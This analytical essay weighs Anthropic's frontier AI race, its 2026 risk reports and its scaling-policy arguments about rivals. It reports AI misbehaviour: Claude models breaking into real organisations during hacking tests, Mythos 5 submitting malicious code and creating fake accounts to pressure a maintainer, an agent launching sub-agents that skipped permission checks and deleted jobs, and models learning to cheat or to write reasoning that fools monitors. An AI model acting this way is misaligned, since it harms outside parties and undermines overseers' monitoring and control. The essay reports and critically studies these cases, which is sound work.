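On the other side, Anthropic says that acceleration may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes. But if Anthropic speeds up everyone equally, the lead stays the same size or gets shorter in months. Acceleration helps only if it stays within democracies, and distillation and leaks spread it to other countries. Distillers who get around regional restrictions are presumably in regions where Anthropic doesn't want to sell. So this is a reason for Anthropic to improve its security, and a reason to go faster only if the security works.

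Anthropic also argues that if advanced AI arrives sooner, developers are more likely to build it with something like today's methods, which tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. This argument depends on today's methods being fairly safe, but Anthropic has itself found that ordinary training on coding tasks can teach a model to cheat and then to misbehave more widely. Faster progress may also bring new methods sooner if AI systems do much of the research.

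The last reason is that if the world reaches highly advanced AI before chips are extremely plentiful, there will be fewer machines to run it on, so it won't be able to speed up its own development as much or give its owners as overwhelming an advantage. This is a serious argument against pausing AI research while chip production continues. But Anthropic accelerates AI both through better methods, which the argument supports, and through investment that increases the supply of chips, which the argument counts against.

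The arguments that acceleration is dangerous seem stronger overall. They apply no matter who is accelerating, while each opposing argument depends on a condition that Anthropic's own behaviour partly undermines. In its summary, Anthropic takes a milder view, calling acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that risks are low.

### A model of the race

Acceleration is one danger of adding a developer. Another is that more competitors may lead each of them to take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple mathematical model of this. It works as follows:

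- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
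- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only adds *ε* to the probability of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*. Each team therefore chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

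When *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the probability of disaster is 25%. With a third team, each chooses 0.5 and the probability doubles to 50%. The third team lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by being reckless.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula depends only on their product. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, every team in a race of two or three chooses complete safety.

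### If the newcomer is more careful

The original model gives every team the same preferences, so it doesn't directly apply to a company like Anthropic. We can extend it by assuming that the third team always chooses complete safety, while the other two still do whatever serves them best. With *e* = 1, the ordinary teams are in equilibrium when each one's safety equals *µ* times its chance of winning. If they both choose safety *s*, the careful team wins with probability (*µ* − 1 + *s*)³/(3*µ*³). Solving the two conditions together gives *s* of about 0.64. The table compares this with the other cases, including one in which the careful team replaces an ordinary team.

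| Teams | Safety level of each ordinary team | Chance that the careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.75 | n/a | 25% |
| Three ordinary | 0.50 | n/a | 50% |
| Two ordinary and one careful | 0.64 | 15% | 31% |
| One ordinary and one careful | 0.90 | 44% | 5% |

Adding a careful team is much better than adding an ordinary one, but worse than adding nobody. The careful team never causes a disaster, but it makes the other two take more risks. It also rarely wins, because its precautions slow it down. Replacing an ordinary team with a careful one reduces the risk by about four-fifths.

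Making the careful team more capable doesn't help at first. If it has enough of a head start to win as often as each of the others, the ordinary teams cut their safety to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises to 33%. The careful team would have to win about 56% of the time before the risk fell back to the original 25%. In this version of the model, then, a careful company should join the race only if it would be well ahead. That conclusion depends on the extreme assumption that the other teams think losing is as bad as a disaster.

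So it matters a lot whether Anthropic became an additional competitor or took the place of another. It has probably done some of both. It competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and chips, which leaves OpenAI with fewer of each than it would otherwise have. But OpenAI didn't drop out, and the industry's revenue has grown faster as Anthropic's share has grown.

The model is also more relevant to the decision to found Anthropic than to the decision to keep it going. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, there would be one fewer competitor, but the others would be stronger. They would keep whatever they had learned from Anthropic, many of its staff would join them, and investors would still know that frontier models make money. Someone could reasonably think that Anthropic should never have entered the race but should now stay in it.

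The model assumes each team's capability is independent of the others', so it leaves out distillation and leaked methods, which makes the newcomer look safer than it should. It also leaves out two ways a careful team could reduce risk, which makes the newcomer look worse than it should. The team could develop safety practices that rivals can adopt without slowing down, or persuade a government to require a minimum level of safety from everyone, which would reduce the pressure to cut it. These are the benefits Anthropic claims, so the model can't refute its argument. But it does show that, with these numbers, the benefits would have to make up for six percentage points of extra risk.

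Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. With the same numbers as before, if every team knows every team's capability, the risk is 52% with two teams and 63% with three. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This is an argument against publicising exactly how capable a company's models are, as Anthropic does with each system card. It isn't an argument against publishing safety methods. It also isn't an argument against publishing evidence that the technology is dangerous, because the teams in the paper's model already know the odds of disaster and real companies may not.

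### Spending a lead on safety

Defenders of Anthropic reply that a careful company with a lead can slow down at the critical moment and take the time to make its systems safe without letting a less careful rival win. It couldn't do this if it were behind or not in the race.

The version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capability fits this reply well. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity. If it is more careful than that, the runner-up would rather take a risk and overtake it than let it win. If the leader is ahead by 0.5 and enmity is 0.75, for example, that level is about 0.67, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster. If the leader insists on complete safety, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to about 50%. A leader can therefore be too careful for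 the size of its lead. It can choose complete safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The reply therefore holds only if Anthropic has a lead large enough to be useful, and it isn't clear that it has had one. Mowshowitz thought in August that the company probably had the most capable models in the world. But GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress, though Mowshowitz suspects that this understates the difference. Acceleration also shortens a lead. If rivals need six months to reach a company's current level at their old pace, they will reach it in three months after doubling that pace.

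The leader also has to know that it is ahead. A developer can test its rivals' public models but not their unreleased ones. Outsiders learned of Model 2 only from the August risk report, and OpenAI has unreleased models too. A company that can't see its rivals' best work will be tempted to assume the worst and hurry. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could tell a leader how much time it has. But the runner-up would learn from the same information how close it is, which makes it reckless in the model of the race. It would probably be safer for the companies to agree on limits first and use the evaluators to check that they are kept.

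The leader also has to be willing to slow down. Anthropic has held back products, including the first Claude and Mythos Preview, and its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a commitment that applies when it leads. But holding back a product doesn't by itself slow research. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, which prevents rivals from distilling it but lets Anthropic's researchers use it to build its successors. On an Anthropic test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before during the months when it was withholding its strongest models. Anthropic may have been devoting more effort to safety at the same time, but there is little sign that it was using its lead to slow down.

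Even a leader that does slow down only gains time. In the model the race ends when the first team finishes, but in reality the second developer still builds its system a few months later, perhaps without the safeguards. The extra time helps only if, by then, rivals have adopted the leader's methods, governments have acted on its warnings, or the public is better protected. Project Glasswing is the best example so far, though it gave defenders only those few weeks to repair their software before a rival's model came close to matching the leader's.

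## How do Anthropic's risk reports weigh benefits against risks?

In its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic formally weighs the benefits of its work at the frontier against the risks, and both times it concludes that the benefits justify the risks. The August report lists Project Glasswing as one of those benefits. The argument takes up a small part of each report, and it depends more on the risks being low than on the benefits being large.

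### What the policy requires

Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to assess each threat separately, describing what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and how much absolute risk remains after them. It then gives an overall assessment of risk before making the risk-benefit determination.

The policy contains only one sentence on weighing benefits against risks. It doesn't specify how to compare them, which benefits count, how certain Anthropic has to be, or what happens if the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Anthropic has to analyse the benefits in more detail only if it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and defends its own work partly by pointing to its rivals.

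Experts at Anthropic assess the risks and write the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for future development and releases. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted final version, so they could notice if the public version were misleading.

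Anthropic releases models when they are ready, and each risk report covers its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The determination is therefore mostly a judgement on what the company has already done, and it doesn't control whether a given model goes on sale. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but that analysis concerns risks and needn't mention benefits.

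### The February 2026 report

In February, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed four catastrophic threats. The table shows those ratings alongside the ones from August.

| Threat | What could happen | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | A model with wide access inside a company or government tampers with its systems, research or decisions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
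| Automated research | AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power, or lets AI systems cause a disaster themselves | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A model helps individuals or small groups with few resources to obtain one | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A model helps a better-resourced team make something far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

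Most of the February ratings rested on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Anthropic thought the model was far from able to fully automate research, and not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's tests. The exception was the rating for known weapons, which depended on safeguards because Opus 4.6 knew a lot about biology and chemistry. These safeguards were classifiers, the vetting of users exempt from them, and a programme to find and fix jailbreaks.

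Anthropic weighed these risks against its beneficial uses, practical safety measures and information. It gave examples of each but no figure for their total value or for the total risk. It concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

The main benefit of releasing Opus 4.6 was helping Anthropic remain a frontier developer, which would let it do good later. Anthropic expects its opportunities to grow as AI becomes more capable and a larger part of the economy. That may be right, but a disappointing year would be little evidence against it, because a company can always believe that its best work lies ahead.

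Anthropic openly acknowledged that the benefits played only a small part in its argument. It wrote that the current risks were low and that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. That section takes up about four of roughly a hundred pages.

### Why low ratings aren't enough

Let *B* be the good Anthropic does beyond the rest of the industry, *R* the expected harm that its own models cause directly, and *A* the harm it causes by speeding up other developers. (*A* is negative if faster development turns out to be safer.) The test passes if *B* > *R* + *A*. Anthropic argues at length that *R* is small and gives examples to show that *B* is positive, but it calls *A* difficult to analyse. If nobody knows *A*, a small *R* doesn't show that the test passes, so Anthropic must also believe that *A* isn't large to reach its conclusion.

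A low probability doesn't guarantee a small *R* either, because the harms are so large. Mowshowitz discusses the rough estimates for new biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic puts the chance that any one capable group tries to make such a weapon at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that the weapon then causes an attack or accident at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such groups.

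Anthropic also writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies a cost of perhaps $20 trillion per event. If, for illustration, Claude raised the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, the expected damage would be $10 million a year at the bottom of Anthropic's range and $4 billion a year at the top. Anthropic thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise those figures to at least $100 million and $40 billion.

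The lower figure is roughly the value of the credits Anthropic gave Glasswing participants. The higher figure would outweigh a great many discounts for charities. Both are compatible with a rating of "low", so readers can't tell from the rating whether modest benefits are enough to outweigh the risk.

Anthropic also measures risks and benefits against different baselines. It counts all the catastrophic risk that remains after its safeguards, even if a rival's model would have posed the same risk, but only the benefits that a rival would not have provided. This is a strict method, since a company trying to make itself look good would count all the benefits and only the risks that a rival would not have posed.

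But the choice of harms works in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic counts only catastrophes as risks, while its benefits include ordinary goods such as cheaper software for nonprofits. The clearest example is cyberattacks, which are not one of the four threats, an omission that Mowshowitz finds odd. Yet the benefits include Glasswing, which helps people defend against them. In June, Anthropic asked lawmakers to make developers test for this danger, so it doesn't consider it trivial. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) also tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. A societal cost-benefit test should include harm of that kind even when it falls well short of catastrophe.

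### What changed in August

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model. No risk rating rose above "low", but the reasons for the changes matter more than the ratings themselves.

Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment much more formally than it did in February. Roughly, it calls a model misaligned when the model's processing contains something that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. It then distinguishes misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment present across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the fraction of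 that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent.

Anthropic considers widespread unknown misalignment very unlikely, but if such misalignment existed, the company thinks it is only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident that it would detect misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but more confident that it could contain it. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the argument. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared the worry that a model can learn to do well on alignment tests without becoming safer.

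Anthropic thought the argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. When it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed that uncertainty to incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In April, Anthropic had already rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as higher than for earlier models, though still very low.

It's less clear when the rating for automated research changed. It was "very low" in the February report, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes it as staying at "low". METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which may explain the difference. Either way, Anthropic was less confident in August, when its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

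Anthropic also redefined two of its thresholds between the reports. In February, the threshold for new weapons applied to a model that could significantly help a capable team make one. Since May, it has applied to a model that could replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. On July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, Anthropic clarified that a model crosses the threshold for automated research only if progress speeds up overall. It is not enough that progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That reason is coherent, but changing a threshold so soon before measuring against it makes the two reports harder to compare.

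### The safeguards that weren't working

The rating for known weapons changed because Anthropic discovered that its February rating had been wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the classifiers that stop Claude helping with biological weapons. About 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on models' answers had 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. Mowshowitz explains that their traffic was exempt because it was labelled as internal use. Anthropic retroactively changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

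Anthropic had therefore based its February determination on a partly false description of its own safeguards. The direct danger was probably small, since people paid to rate answers seem unlikely to be bioterrorists. A rating of "low" would presumably also have passed the test. Anthropic's main worry, which seems the right one, is that there may be similar gaps it hasn't found.

Mowshowitz discusses several other failures that Anthropic disclosed in August. One concerns the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If the reward in training depends on this reasoning, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the monitoring less useful. Anthropic had accidentally let the reward depend on the reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had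 believed it had removed almost all the causes, but then found more.

A bug also caused Anthropic to train an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave, when it had meant to train the model only to report misbehaviour. Anthropic restarted the training from before the mistake. In another case, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed when one of these agents deleted unrelated jobs.

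None of these mistakes caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. It reasonably counts such publications among its benefits. But the mistakes also belong on the risk side of the test, because they are evidence about how much harm Anthropic would fail to prevent, the part of its formula that depends on its own competence.

### Break-ins during tests

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating did affect outsiders. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21.

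A separate incident occurred in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported in October that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident is better evidence of what Mythos 5 would do under those conditions than of what it would do for an ordinary customer.

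These events did little direct harm, and a few successful medical projects could easily outweigh it. They matter more as evidence about the larger risk. Claude models sometimes attack real targets during a test, and Anthropic didn't discover its own three cases until it went back through old records. Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but it's hard to judge whether one step was enough because it hasn't published a definition of the steps.

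### Model 2

The most capable system in the August report, Model 2, was available only inside Anthropic. Anthropic described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but said the jump was not as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company first used the model in a limited way, in teams with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the review before this internal use was much shorter than the one before a public release, and such reviews rely mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

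Model 2's benefits and risks are harder to weigh because people outside Anthropic can't use it. Charities can't get a discount on it, and scientists elsewhere can't use it to read the literature, so its benefits have to come from the research that Anthropic does with it, including safety research, and from helping Anthropic stay at the frontier. Customers can't misuse it, but it works on Anthropic's own research, where sabotage would matter most. It scored 62.8% on the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, below the about 85% that Anthropic would expect from a full replacement.

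Readers can't tell from a determination about Anthropic as a whole whether using Model 2 was worth the risk. The public versions of Claude might do enough good to outweigh the company's overall risks even if Model 2's own risks outweigh its benefits. Anthropic says in its policy that it will assess each model, while grouping similar ones. A separate determination for Model 2 would be more informative.

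### How large are the benefits?

Anthropic listed more benefits in August. Mowshowitz reports that, besides Glasswing and the beneficial deployments, the list included the company's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, the Advanced AI Framework, its safeguards, its research on model alignment and welfare, and its work on job disruption. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its continued development outweighed the risks.

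Some of these entries overlap with the risk side. A safeguard on Claude has already lowered the risk rating, so it should count as a benefit only if other developers copy it. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public likewise avoided a danger Anthropic itself had created. The repairs defenders made during the delay are a better candidate for a benefit.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, an annual account of the company's progress towards its charter, gives the most detailed figures on beneficial uses. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a full day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards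 also showed that over 6,000 women had attended prenatal appointments, but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker attending.

These are worthwhile uses, but the figures mostly measure activity rather than results. A faster Ebola report saves staff time, but it saves lives only if somebody acts sooner because of it. The team in Burkina Faso is still investigating the gap in births, part of which may reflect women who had not yet given birth. Of the 10,000 scientists Anthropic counted in February, some may have made discoveries with the help of its literature tools, while others may have saved only a little time.

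It is even harder to say how much of this good depends on Anthropic. Turning clinic registers into dashboards is useful work, but a rival's model could probably have done it. Under Anthropic's own rule, the benefit would then be only what Claude did better, plus any help a rival would not have given. Anthropic has a team that gives its most socially useful customers about as much support as its highest-paying ones. That is the right kind of evidence that some of the good depends on Anthropic, because it shows effort beyond selling a good model. The discounts for nonprofits are also generous, but they mostly transfer money from Anthropic to the nonprofits.

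The case is stronger in cybersecurity, where Anthropic was ahead for a time. Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical or high-severity flaws in widely used software, presumably in large part through Glasswing. In April, Carvão (2026) called Glasswing "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The lasting value of finding flaws also depends on how many remain. Stamos told Platformer that, optimistically, there is a huge but finite number of flaws to find and repair, while pessimistically, every new model will reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. 33,000 discoveries are permanent progress if the number is finite, but otherwise defenders will need the newest models indefinitely, and the companies selling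 those models will also be improving attackers' tools.

Some people doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an industry figure with access to Glasswing called some of the public statements exaggerated and said the model was simply better at coding than its predecessors. If that is right, Glasswing did less good than Anthropic believes, but Mythos Preview was also less dangerous, so the criticism doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken the case that the benefits outweighed the risks.

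### What would make the test fail?

Anthropic has not said in advance what finding would lead it to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. Between February and August, its risk ratings rose, one of the old ratings turned out to be too low, its models broke into three organisations, and its monitoring proved less reliable than it had thought, but its conclusion stayed the same. Anthropic still judged every risk to be low, and METR agreed with it about automated research, so the unchanged conclusion doesn't prove that the test is a formality. But readers can't tell how much worse the findings would have to be for Anthropic to change its conclusion.

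A risk rating of "high" might not stop Anthropic from going ahead. Under the policy, the company could argue that its rivals pose much the same risk, and proceed if the board and the Trust approved. Crossing one of the thresholds leads to planned safeguards and sometimes to an external review, but not automatically to a halt.

Anthropic's reasoning suggests that some findings should change its mind. The most serious would be that a model had already sabotaged safety research without anyone noticing, since this would raise the risk and discredit much of the evidence that the risk was low. Another would be that a developer with poor safeguards had reached a dangerous capability many months early by copying Claude. Anthropic might also find that the benefits are smaller because rivals ignore its safety practices and governments ignore its advice. The remaining benefits would then come mainly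 from useful deployments, which could justify a small risk but hardly a large one.

A cost-benefit test also needs an alternative to compare against, and Anthropic doesn't specify one. Suppose that developing AI at its present pace is worth 10 units to society, and that going at half the pace is worth 15. The present pace passes the test but is still the worse choice. Anthropic could also stop training stronger models while continuing to sell the ones it has, or reserve its best internal model for safety research. With some of these options it might lose its place at the frontier, while others might set it back only a few months. Anthropic has made choices like these before, such as holding back Mythos Preview, so it evidently does compare alternatives, but the February determination doesn't include such a comparison.

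Anthropic had not published a third report by early December, and under the policy's timetable the next is due by mid-February 2027. That report would be much more useful if Anthropic named the alternatives it had rejected and stated what level of risk, from which threat, would lead it to conclude that the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

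## May a developer proceed because its rivals pose the same risk?

Almost any company doing something dangerous can argue that its rivals would pose much the same risk if it stopped. Sometimes the argument is correct, and one company's withdrawal would protect nobody.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The argument is about marginal risk, the danger that a developer adds to what its rivals already pose. Absolute risk is the danger before the rivals' share is subtracted, and Anthropic has defined it in two ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the absolute risk from a threat as the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic's February risk report defines it as the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

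Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If one developer withdraws, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. That developer's absolute risk was 2% under the policy's definition and 9.6% under the February definition, but its marginal risk was about 1.8 percentage points.

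Under the February definition, careless rivals cannot make a developer look safer. If the other four developers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the actual total risk would be 20.2%. The careful developer's absolute risk would still be 9.6%, because absolute risk is calculated as if every developer behaved like the one being assessed.

In this example, withdrawing lowers the total risk as long as the other developers carry on as before. Anthropic argues that they wouldn't. If a careful developer's departure raised each of the other four developers' risk from 2% to 2.5%, perhaps because they lost its safety research, the total would return to 9.6%.

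Suppose instead that the danger comes from one attacker, who needs a model's help and has a 2% chance of succeeding whichever of the five models they use. If one developer withdraws, the attacker uses another developer's model and the risk stays at 2%. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although the five together make the attack possible.

| Source of the danger | Risk with five developers | Risk if one withdraws | Risk if all withdraw |
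|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, independently | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Each developer, but a withdrawal makes the others more dangerous | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0% |
| One attacker who can use any of the models | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Real threats resemble different rows. Help with a known kind of biological weapon is closest to the last row, because the attacker can choose among different developers' models. But an attacker will prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, so the developer of that model can't use the excuse that its rivals pose the same risk. If it withdrew, the attacker would have to get past a rival's stronger safeguards.

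Sabotage by a model inside its own developer is closer to the first row. If Anthropic stopped using Claude for its own research, Claude could no longer sabotage that research, whatever OpenAI's models were doing at OpenAI. The argument from rivals is therefore weaker here, but it still has some force because developers train their models in similar ways. The models may share a flaw, in which case the danger would remain at the other companies.

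### From a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage from an old online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited it to rebut a critic.

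Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes what a pause would involve. If a model needed stronger protections that Anthropic couldn't put in place, the company would first look for equally strong ones it could adopt sooner. If it found none, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one or, if the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

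According to Williams and Freund, the promise has had an exception since the first version. The exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

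Before version 3, the argument from marginal risk appeared in a footnote to the policy and applied only when a rival was at or near the threshold. In version 3, it became the main reason for the policy's design. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer study safety at the frontier or provide the other benefits of working there. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

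Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if its competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with more modest safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model at higher levels of capability. The new policy instead recommends that security to the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

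Version 3 also changed how Anthropic takes the benefits of being a frontier developer into account. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it chose its thresholds and safeguards. A model that crossed a threshold then needed the safeguards, whatever its benefits. Under version 3, Anthropic weighs the benefits again when it decides whether to proceed. These include its safety research and its influence on policy, and because a pause would put both at risk, they now count as reasons not to pause.

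This argument is coherent, but it makes stopping harder to justify when stopping might matter most. As AI becomes more dangerous, safety research and credible warnings seem more valuable, so the case for continuing development gets stronger. The argument also works much better against a long pause than a short one. A company that stopped for two years might well become irrelevant, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and remained a frontier developer.

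### What Anthropic must do to use the argument

Version 3.4 has a special procedure for going ahead on these grounds. It applies when Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high, and justifies its decision partly by the risk that other developers pose anyway. The risk report must then cover four more subjects:

- **Competitors.** What Anthropic knows about how its present and future models and safeguards compare with theirs.
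- **The decision.** How those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
- **Benefits.** What good would come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including for its mission, safety research and policy work.
- **Advocacy.** What it did to warn the public and to encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Anthropic doesn't define "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose authority this rule limits, has the duty of interpreting the policy. The officer therefore has a large say in whether the rule applies.

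The advocacy requirement is probably the best part of the procedure. A developer that says it can't stop alone ought to be trying to get everyone to stop, or at least slow down, and the procedure requires it to show that it is. The analysis of competitors is weaker because Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models or test most of their internal safeguards. It also has little reason to judge them generously, since its own marginal risk appears smaller the worse they look.

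Anthropic has not needed the procedure in its first two risk reports because it rated every threat as low or very low, but it discussed marginal risk in both. Mowshowitz likes that the August report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Covering both should help readers see how much of the reassurance comes from the comparison with rivals.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also makes three commitments about competitors in an appendix to the policy. The first two concern *highly capable* models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

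| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
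| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. The second commitment is also fragile, because it applies only when every relevant competitor is careful.

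Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says that it can pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It added the point about other circumstances in April, five weeks after version 3 appeared. This discretion leaves room for good judgment but gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

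### The threshold Anthropic met in November

These rules became much less hypothetical on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than to anything it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

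Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI is progressing at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and that progress is likely to accelerate further. Double means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

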